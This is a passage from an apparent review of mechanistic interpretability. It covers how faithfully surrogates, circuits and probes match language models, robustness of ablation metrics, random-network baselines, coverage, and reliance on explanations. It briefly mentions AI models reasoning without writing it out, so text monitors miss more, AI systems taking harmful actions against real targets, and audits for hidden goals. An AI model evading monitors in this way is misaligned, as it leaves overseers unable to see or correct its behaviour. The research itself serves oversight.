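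A surrogate can pass this test by memorising the replies. A formula with four adjustable weights can usually fit any four replies exactly, even random numbers, giving an R² of 1. A low R² can also mislead, because noise in the replies lowers it, as may have happened with LAMP.

### New cases

The analyst can hold back some messages when building the surrogate, then compare its answers to them with the language model's. For text, a common measure is the top-token match, the share of inputs on which both models rank the same token first. This figure needs a baseline, because if the clinic's language model answers "wait" to 90 of 100 messages, a surrogate that always answers "wait" matches it on 90 per cent of them.

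The engineer's rule would also do well on new messages, because new young patients write casually too. It would fail on casual messages from older patients. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study AI training, recommends tests like this, where the proposed mechanism should still work but rival shortcuts no longer do.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show that how well a simplified model matches the original depends heavily on which new cases the analyst tests. They trained small two-layer transformers to match each closing bracket to the right opening one, then simplified the second layer by reducing its queries and keys to four dimensions. On new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100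 per cent of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

Another simplification, which let each token attend to only one other token, erred in the opposite direction. When the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original network was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified one did slightly better. Someone who studied either simplified network would misjudge how the original performs on unfamiliar input.

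### Changes inside the network

An analyst with the weights can switch off part of the network by replacing its value, then check whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, mean ablation uses its average over other prompts, and resample ablation, or patching, copies it from a run on a different prompt.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a convincing result that depended on this choice. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, that affect its answers to two-option questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Researchers often accept this sort of evidence, and here it seems to show that the 12 neurons store facts about capitals.

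But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The answer depends on that constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about any particular country.

Patching gave better evidence on two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into a run on the full question. The model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Across three small models, the same kind of shift occurred in 28 of 32 cases, but never with random neurons. But values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the right answer's lead, so some of the effect comes from disrupting the computation,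 regardless of what the new values represent.

### Individual steps

The strictest test assigns each step of the explanation to a specific part of the network. Suppose the engineer claims certain hidden-state values hold the patient's age. The analyst runs the language model on a 64-year-old's message, copies those values into the run on the 34-year-old's message, and checks whether "wait" becomes "urgent". This swap is called an interchange intervention. Mechanistic fidelity is the share of swaps whose result the explanation predicts.

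If the analyst searches through enough combinations of values, some may produce the predicted answers even though the network does not work that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a proof that existing methods of this type can produce explanations even for random networks. A swap can also activate a route through the network that is normally idle. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues called such results "interpretability illusions". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion also rules out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

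A transcoder can also work differently from the network it replaces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that finding no "deception circuit" in the transcoder therefore does not show that the original model is safe. For the same reason, interventions in the original model are better evidence for an attribution graph than completeness scores are.

### When one language model stands in for another

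Outsiders cannot run the internal tests on a closed model, so they often study an open one and hope the findings carry over. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta measured how well this works by comparing 11 models: four from the Llama family, four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages.

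For each question they recorded ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no), which is positive when the model leans towards "yes". They then compared two models, S and T, at three levels. The observational level concerns answers:

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ of S, ℓ of T)

Here r² is the squared correlation, which is 1 when either list of numbers predicts the other perfectly along a straight line. For the causal level, they deleted one sentence at a time, 27,516 deletions in all, and recorded the change Δℓ:

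attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ of S, Δℓ of T)

The structural level, which they call mechanistic fidelity, concerns what the deletion does inside the network. If Δz is the change in the rescaled last hidden state, and v is the fixed direction that separates "yes" from "no", then

Δℓ = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine of the angle between them)

A deletion can therefore change the hidden state a lot without affecting the answer, if the change is at right angles to v. Chlenski and colleagues compared the length and the angle separately, and also compared the models' attention patterns. The table gives the median over pairs of models. The first two rows cover all 11 models, and the others cover the five open models whose internal values the team recorded.

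| Quantity compared | Sentences deleted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (prediction fidelity) | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Effect of each deletion on the answer (attribution fidelity) | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Length of the internal change | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Angle to the "yes"–"no" direction | 0.201 | 0.019 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |

The models mostly gave the same answers and attended to the same sentences, but the sentences that affected their answers often differed. Noise does not explain the low agreement of 0.451 on which sentences mattered, because repeated measurements agreed at 0.913 or better. Attention in an open model predicted almost nothing about the effect of deletions in another model, with a median r² of 0.002. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither prediction fidelity nor mechanistic fidelity implies attribution fidelity.

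That conclusion holds up, but the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 overstates the difference between agreeing on answers and agreeing on reasons. Suppose two models answer eight questions. On the four where the answer is "yes", the first model's values of ℓ are 3, 3, 5 and 5, and the second's are 3, 5, 3 and 5. On the other four, the values are the same but negative. Within each group, the two models' confidence is unrelated, so r² is 0. Over all eight questions, r² is 0.89 because both models separate "yes" from "no".

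The BoolQ results show the same effect. Prediction fidelity falls to 0.498 among questions whose true answer is "yes" and 0.407 among those whose true answer is "no", while attribution fidelity is 0.428 and 0.429. When both models answer correctly, prediction fidelity is lower than attribution fidelity, at 0.214 against 0.559 for "yes" and 0.197 against 0.508 for "no". This is not good evidence that the models agree more on reasons than on answers, because selecting only correct answers restricts the range of ℓ, which tends to lower a correlation.

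In some cases, an open model is a more useful guide than the averages suggest. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen 2.5 14B's own answer, Qwen identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time. Chance would give 29 per cent, and choosing the sentence by word overlap gave 63 per cent. On the remaining questions, Qwen's success rate was 47 per cent. All of these tests used fixed answer choices, so they do not show how well models can stand in for one another when writing freely.

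### Circuit scores and the choices behind them

Scores for circuits vary a lot with how researchers calculate them, even for a single well-studied circuit. In 2023 Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 Small for the task with Kelly and Jack, where the model has to supply the right name. They switched off everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one remained:

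lead recovered = (lead with only the circuit) ÷ (lead in the full model) × 100

The original test gave a score of 87 per cent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated it with other reasonable settings. They switched off either whole components or only the connections between them, using mean or resample ablation, at every token or only where the circuit specified. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, while others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

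The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's leads are 2 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200, which average to 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. The circuit matched the model on average but failed to match it on many individual prompts.

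Some of this variation arises because different ablation methods measure different things. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including information that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation keeps that shared information. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Three search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly, as long as the researchers defined "correct" with the same kind of ablation that the search used.

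Circuits also vary with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled their prompts with replacement 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared connections. Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap further. On a task that asks for a year later than the one in the prompt, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections. The smaller circuit disagreed with the full model on 20 per cent of prompts and the larger on 19 per cent, so their error rates are almost no help in choosing between them.

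Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined what this would mean for an audit by trying 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 Small and the name task. Just under half the combinations yielded a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and dominant layers. The statements differed in 73 per cent of pairs. About 48 per cent of the statements placed the behaviour in the early layers and 44 per cent in the late ones.

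Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, statements only about layers still differed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The search therefore finds something real about the model, but two auditors could easily file contradictory reports. Mahale studied only one model and one task.

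*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits were functionally interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Mahale's circuits were not, since two of them succeeded on the same prompts hardly more often than expected by chance. But the Pythia study changed the inputs, while Mahale mainly changed the method.

### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

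Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced single scores with statistical tests of what an ideal circuit should do:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network are unrelated to those of the full model.
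- **Minimality:** every connection matters more than an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two came from networks compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known in advance.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
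| Repeating an earlier sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Completing a name | fail | fail | fail |
| Giving a later year | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the name circuit and 50 per cent of those in the year circuit with little effect. Both circuits still matched the model better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so they were far from arbitrary. Passing an equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

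The damage from switching off a circuit also proved an unreliable measure of that circuit's importance. When the replacement values came from altered prompts, switching off the name circuit or the year circuit did more damage than switching off the entire model.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

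*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on AI models has a similar problem. Methods that score input words, train probes, extract features or search for circuits have all produced plausible results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A basic remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

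If none of 20 random copies matches the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Words such as "awful" reveal a lot by themselves, and enough of that information remains after a pass through random layers for a probe to find it. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

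A third experiment repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's search for a world map in the much smaller Pythia-160M. The model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers stored for each token, predicted locations with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The trained layers' advantage over random ones was statistically clear by the end of the network, but a large part of the map was present before the first layer. Garg's spelling baseline led to a similar correction.

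Random copies are a low bar, and the paper's larger proposal is to treat every explanation as an estimate. The researcher first specifies the questions that the explanation should answer (such as what happens when a given neuron is off), the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error D. The best explanation e is the one that minimises

L(e) = average over the questions of D(the network's answer, e's answer)

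The remaining error shows whether any explanation of the allowed kind is adequate. The researcher should also repeat the analysis on resampled data, and report a range of explanations if several fit about equally well. The researcher can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but these steps make that choice visible.

### Two mechanisms that fit the same data

More data reduces random error, but it can't help when the questions don't distinguish between the candidate models. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. The paper on dead salmon gives a minimal example that fits the clinic. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each switch on when a message mentions chest pain, and the answer is "urgent" if either is on. One analyst claims that only A matters, another that only B does, and a third that both do.

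| Test | Real network | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | urgent | urgent | urgent | urgent |
| No chest pain | wait | wait | wait | wait |
| No chest pain, A forced on | urgent | urgent | wait | urgent |
| No chest pain, B forced on | urgent | wait | urgent | urgent |

The first two rows fit all three claims, and a million more messages would not change that. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple and both are wrong. The interventions in the last two rows show which claim is right. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the claims.

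*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested for non-identifiability, where more than one explanation fits the same network, in networks small enough to list every possible explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. There are signs of the same problem in larger models. Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it alone. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability, since noise in the estimates can also cause them.

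### What a careful study should report

Many of these checks are cheap, because they reuse recorded values or need only a few extra runs of the model. A study that presents an extracted model as an account of a language model should report:

- The inputs that the explanation covers, with results on inputs that played no part in building it. Some of these should separate it from a likely rival, as casual messages from older patients would.
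- Scores for simple baselines, such as a constant answer, random components of the same number, and the same method applied to randomised networks.
- The exact method of switching parts off, with results for at least one alternative. Values from other prompts help to distinguish specific content from a signal that every answer needs.
- The spread of scores across prompts and the worst cases, along with the average and the order of averaging.
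- The stability of the result when the researchers redraw the data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.
- The remaining error, and any other explanations that fit about as well.
- The level at which the researchers tested the match. Agreement on answers supports a claim about answers, and a claim about which inputs or internal steps produced them needs interventions on those inputs or steps.

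## How much is covered, and whether fragments can be joined

An extracted model can pass all of these tests and still cover very little of what a language model does. Published coverage figures for different methods are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Extracted model | Published figure | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas for relations | 48% | 47 relations chosen by the researchers |
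| Attribution graphs that gave insight | about 25% | prompts the researchers tried |
| Replacement score of one attribution graph | 0.61 | influence on a single output |
| Linear probe for the Othello board | 99.6% | squares on the board |
| Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% | poles in one language model |
| GPTKB v1.5 | 100 million triples | an unknown total |

The studies do not provide the information needed to convert one of these figures into another. Suppose one message in 20 asks for a stored fact of the kind that linear formulas describe, and the relations in those messages resemble the 47 in the test. The formulas would then work for 48 per cent of those messages, or 2.4 per cent of all messages. Multiplying the 25 per cent for attribution graphs by 0.61 also does not show that the graphs explain 15 per cent of the model's behaviour, because the other 39 per cent of the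 influence might determine the answer on every prompt.

Even a single measure can look high or low depending on its scale. Researchers often score sparse autoencoders by "loss recovered". The loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. They replace one layer's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstruction and calculate

loss recovered = (loss with the layer set to zero − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the layer set to zero − original loss)

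Suppose the loss is 12 with the layer set to zero, 2.2 with the reconstruction inserted and 2.0 in the original model. The reconstruction then scores 9.8 ÷ 10, or 98 per cent. But the last few tenths of loss take the most compute to remove in training. If loss follows 1.7 + k · compute^(−0.15), a curve of the usual shape, then going from 2.0 to 2.2 is equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Nanda replied that the right curve for a given model is hard to find, which makes the conversion uncertain. The objection to the 98 per cent figure holds despite this uncertainty, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that almost any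 reconstruction looks good by comparison.

### What the uncovered part can hide

Suppose a set of extracted rules covers 25 per cent of the clinic's messages and agrees with the language model on 95 per cent of those. If someone used the rules to predict the language model everywhere, the overall agreement would be

overall agreement = 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × u

where u is the unknown agreement on the other messages. It could be anywhere from 23.75 per cent, if u is 0, to 98.75 per cent, if u is 1. To claim 90 per cent overall, the engineer would need evidence that u is at least 88 per cent, and no number of tests on the covered messages can supply it.

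Those tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate for covered messages. If the rules fail on a share p of these messages, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 random ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent, so 300 tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The engineer also has to decide which messages count as covered before testing. If he finds two failures among patients with diabetes and then restricts the rules to patients without it, the 300 tests no longer support the 1 per cent limit, and he needs a fresh sample.

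Publishing only the cases that worked makes coverage look wider than it is. A reader who sees ten clear diagrams can't tell whether the researchers tried ten prompts or a thousand, so even a rough estimate, such as the one prompt in four given for attribution graphs, is useful. Publishing only successes also raises the share of published explanations that are wrong. Suppose a team studies 100 prompts, of which 20 have a simple explanation that the method can find, and it finds 16 of them. On each of the other 80 prompts, a wrong explanation has a 5 per cent chance of passing the team's checks, so four wrong explanations pass. Although the checks let through only one wrong explanation in 20, one in five of the team's 20 published explanations is wrong.

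The successes are also unlikely to be typical. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) suggests that networks contain some readable structure that accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, plus a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also matter for performance. On this view, the field has succeeded with the readable part and made little progress on the tail. If that is right, extending a method from a quarter of prompts to half may be much harder than reaching the first quarter.

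### Range, accuracy and simplicity

A surrogate that covers a wider range is usually less accurate or more complex. Yao and colleagues' objective adds the mismatch on the neighbourhood N to a penalty for complexity. To see how it treats range, suppose three surrogates describe the language model's answers to 1,000 chest-pain messages, and the penalty is 0.02 per condition.

| Surrogate | Messages in N | Conditions | Mismatch | Penalty | Total |
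|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule for everyone | 1,000 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Short rule, patients over 40 only | 600 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Long rule for everyone | 1,000 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The second surrogate scores much better, and it isn't penalized for leaving 400 messages unexplained, because the objective takes N as given. An analyst who cares about coverage has to add a penalty, for example μ times the share of messages outside N. The second surrogate's total is then 0.12 + 0.4μ, so it remains better only while μ is below 0.5. Data can't determine μ or the penalty per condition, because they depend on how much harm a gap in coverage could do and how long a rule the reader will tolerate.

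A single model for everyone can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Yao and colleagues list several ways such a model fails when the data mix different groups. The most serious is Simpson's paradox. These invented counts of "urgent" answers illustrate it.

| Patients | Message mentions sweating | Message does not |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 160 of 800 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 40 and over | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
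| All | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |

In both age groups, the language model answers "urgent" more often when a message mentions sweating. Over all patients, it does so about half as often, because most messages that mention sweating come from younger people, who get "urgent" less often. An analyst who fitted one rule to the totals would wrongly report that mentioning sweating makes the model less likely to answer "urgent". The analyst can't detect the mistake from the answers alone without knowing that age separates the groups, and nobody has a list of the groups in a large language model.

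### Joining rules that overlap

If wide models are misleading and narrow ones leave gaps, one remedy is to collect many narrow ones. That requires deciding which one applies to a new message and what to do when two give conflicting answers.

The clinic's first two rules, "under 40: wait" and "sweating: urgent", give different answers for the 34-year-old. The first applies to 400 messages and the second to 300. Suppose 130 messages fall under both, and the language model answers "wait" to 120 of these. Together the rules cover 400 + 300 − 130 = 570 messages. The third rule, for patients over 60 with sweating and pain in the left arm, adds no messages to this total because the sweating rule already covers the eight it applies to.

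The joined rules match the language model on 544 of the 570 messages (95 per cent) if the age rule takes priority, and on 434 (76 per cent) if the sweating rule does. The engineer should therefore put age first to describe the model. A doctor writing advice should put sweating first, because the clinicians marked 98 per cent of the sweating messages "urgent". Settling conflicts in favour of the medically sensible rule will make the joined rules less faithful to the model.

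Fragments can also form a chain, with the output of one feeding the next. If each of three fragments is right 95 per cent of the time, all three are right together at least 85 per cent of the time. With ten fragments, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50 per cent, though all ten are right together about 60 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. These figures assume that every fragment receives inputs from the range in which the analyst tested it.

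### When local explanations disagree

Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, checked whether local explanation methods agree about the same network. They applied seven methods, including LIME and SHAP, to nine collections of texts, ranging from spam messages to tweets labelled for the moral values they express. Each method scores the words in one text at a time. Agiollo and colleagues combined the scores for each lemma (the dictionary form of a word) over many texts, then measured how strongly the combined scores correlated between methods.

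Agiollo and colleagues found that the methods were only loosely correlated. They had expected the methods to differ on single texts but converge over many, since the network is the same throughout. They argue that disagreement between methods makes at least one of the explanations unreliable, and possibly all of them.

Some methods for scoring a word's importance measure how fast the output changes when the numbers representing the word change slightly, while others measure what happens when the word is removed. Their scores can differ without either being wrong. An analyst still can't treat scores from different methods as parts of one explanation, and a reader who sees only one heat map of important words can't tell how much another method's map would differ.

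Their own way of building a larger explanation, GELPE, avoids the conflict by using just one method:

1. Run one local method over many texts and keep the lemmas with the highest combined scores.
2. Turn each text into a row of ones and zeros that records which of these lemmas, and which combinations of them, it contains.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the language model's answers from these rows.
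4. Write one rule for each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree.

For the clinic, a very small tree might give this program, in which "\+" means "not":

```
urgent :- word(chest), word(sweat).
wait :- word(chest), \+ word(sweat).
wait :- \+ word(chest).
```

In GELPE, the local explanations only supply the vocabulary. The tree learns its rules from scratch using the language model's answers, so GELPE does not really join fragments. A poor vocabulary therefore shows up as low agreement with the language model instead of affecting the rules unnoticed.

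Agiollo and colleagues report that the programs imitate the language models with high fidelity on a broad set of the collections, while using less time and energy. They also suggest that a language model is not always the best choice for such tasks. This is plausible for spam, where a few words are enough to identify most messages. But the fidelity result covers only agreement on answers, in tasks that sort texts into a few classes.

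The program also answers every message, because every message ends up at some leaf, so its coverage can look complete even where its answers are wrong. For example, "I have no chest pain and I'm not sweating" contains both words, so the small program above marks it "urgent". A bigger tree could also check for "no" and "not", but the program would be longer. Agreement should be reported for each leaf, because a gap that was visible in a collection of separate rules becomes a leaf where the program is often wrong.

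### Joining the diagrams of single prompts

Each attribution graph holds for one prompt, so a general description would need the connections between features that apply in every prompt. An analyst can calculate these connections, called virtual weights, from the model's weights. Each virtual weight gives the direct effect that one feature would have on another if both were active.

Features have far too many connections to one another, and many of these appear to mean nothing. All features write to and read from the same hidden state. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but a transcoder may have 10 million features. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so nearly every feature slightly affects nearly every other. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language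 model*, study the connections that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour, which they call interference weights. Some of these are large, and they can join features that never occur together in real text. For example, a feature for cardiology might connect strongly to one for chess openings.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had already found many virtual weights that went unused over millions of tokens. Researchers can discount these by checking which features are active together, but the description then depends on the texts used for the check, so it is no longer fully general. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer model small enough to examine weight by weight, and scored each weight by how much it changes the output and how much it helps. Their results matter for joining fragments because they concern the case where every feature is perfectly readable,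 and even then the connections would need sorting.

Another obstacle to joining fragments is that separate studies may not identify the same features. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the features of the same model reported different results. Two diagrams can't be joined at "possible heart attack" if the features with that name respond to different things.

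### Guarantees from a partial understanding

One line of research judges a partial explanation only by what can be proved with it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Running a network on every possible list gives its exact accuracy but becomes impossible as lists get longer. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with much less calculation.

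Take lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, which makes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The explanation is that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The values here are invented, and the network is simplified so that a number's attention score depends only on the number. Let a be the share of attention on the largest number. Full attention there would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of any other, and full attention elsewhere would put it at most 12 points behind, so

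lead of the right answer ≥ 10a − 12(1 − a)

If the largest number's attention score is at least d above the others, softmax guarantees that a is at least 1/(1 + 3e^(−d)). For d = 2, this bound is 0.71 and the lead is at least 3.6, so the answer must be right. For d = 1, the bound is 0.48 and the lead could be as low as −1.5, so the proof fails, even if the network gets every such list right.

Suppose the analyst finds that d is at least 2 unless two numbers are consecutive, such as 41 and 42. The proof then works for every list in which no number is exactly one below the largest. There are 63⁴ + 1 such lists, so the network's accuracy is at least 93.9 per cent. The calculation needs a few thousand values from the network's tables instead of 16.8 million runs of the network. It counts every list the proof doesn't cover as an error, the same assumption that gives the pessimistic end of the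 range in the clinic's coverage calculation.

The bound weakens as the analysis becomes less detailed. A cruder analysis of attention might guarantee d = 2 only when the other numbers are equal to the largest or at least ten below it. The guaranteed accuracy of the same network would then be 54.5 per cent. An analyst who knew nothing about where attention goes would have to allow for a = 0 and could guarantee almost nothing.

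Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was unstructured error. Real networks deviate from any neat description in many small ways, and a proof has to assume that all the deviations push in the worst direction. A thousand random deviations of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.3, but their worst case is 10, more than enough to cancel the lead of 3.6. In deep networks, these allowances accumulate from layer to layer.

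The method can also expose an explanation that only sounds right. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), studied small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Earlier published explanations of such networks gave no useful bound on accuracy.

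These networks are tiny, and their tasks have an exact definition of the right answer, which nobody has for chest pain. A proof could in principle still guarantee fidelity, meaning that a surrogate agrees with the language model on a stated set of messages, but the worst cases would pile up far more severely.

### Why two large teams changed course

For years, the most ambitious aim in this field was to take a network apart completely and describe how the parts work together. The Google DeepMind team announced in December 2025 that it had given up that aim as its main goal over the previous year. Its researchers were disappointed by their own progress and by that of others, and they listed several obstacles:

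- Networks seem to spread concepts over many neurons, and even over several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a large error that shows no sign of disappearing. Larger ones pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error contains real content.
- When researchers switch one part off, other parts compensate, which blurs the results of interventions.
- Current models write long chains of reasoning, use tools and choose words partly at random, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction.

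The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders and now thinks it measured the wrong thing. Lower reconstruction error is better, but nobody knew how low it had to be for any particular use. When the researchers tested one use directly, they found that classifiers built from readable features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data. Autoencoders did help find things nobody had thought to look for. The team now recommends choosing a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first and judging all methods by their results on the task. In an interview summary, the podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

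Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by decomposing them. Over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey first gives reasons for urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. AI systems have also taken harmful actions against real targets, and the causes need to be found.

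The urgency of other work is not evidence that full decomposition is impossible. The obstacles DeepMind met are closer to such evidence, although the team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. It wants work on full decomposition to continue as one of several approaches.

### The case for carrying on

Some critics think that judging research by tasks will leave too little support for work that leads to understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important breakthroughs seldom have a predictable use, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of theirs. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that studying a network's internals takes more resources than studying its replies, yet has to outperform less demanding methods on the same measure. Research then survives because it scores well,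 whether or not it improves anyone's understanding.

DeepMind's team accepts part of this, though its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. It replies to the rest that a task can itself test understanding. Researchers can hide a goal in a model and ask colleagues to find it, or predict which small change to a prompt will alter the answer. This seems right for claims about single behaviours but is less convincing for the long tail of rules of thumb, where a complete description might be valuable because nobody knows which behaviour to test.

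Cammarata disputes the first obstacle on DeepMind's list. He and his colleagues had found almost nothing they could read in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network that helped establish the case against interpreting individual neurons. He retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable, with smaller networks using coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars. If he is right, the error that autoencoders leave may be due more to the autoencoders than to the networks, and researchers gave up on reading networks directly too early.

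Explaining an answer would still require joining the readable parts. If 90 per cent of a language model's neuron poles are understood, and an answer depends on 50 of them chosen independently, the chance that all 50 are understood is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Real computations may depend mostly on the understood poles, which would make the chance much higher, or on the exceptions. Cammarata treats the 90 per cent as a rough indication, partly because it changes with the threshold for weak activations. His retrained image network is a better test of the ambitious programme because it is small enough for someone to try to write down how all its neurons work together and then check the description on new images.

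## How people use partial explanations

An explanation of a language model affects a patient only through what its readers do. The gastroenterologists in the LAMP study judged individual findings but did not use the explanations to make decisions. Other researchers have tested decisions directly by showing people an AI system's answer, with or without an explanation, and counting how often they decide correctly.

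### Trust and calibrated reliance

Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a questionnaire, while reliance is what people do with the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that a person can report high trust in a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. Trust and reliance are also only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people in which participants' ratings of their own reliance explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

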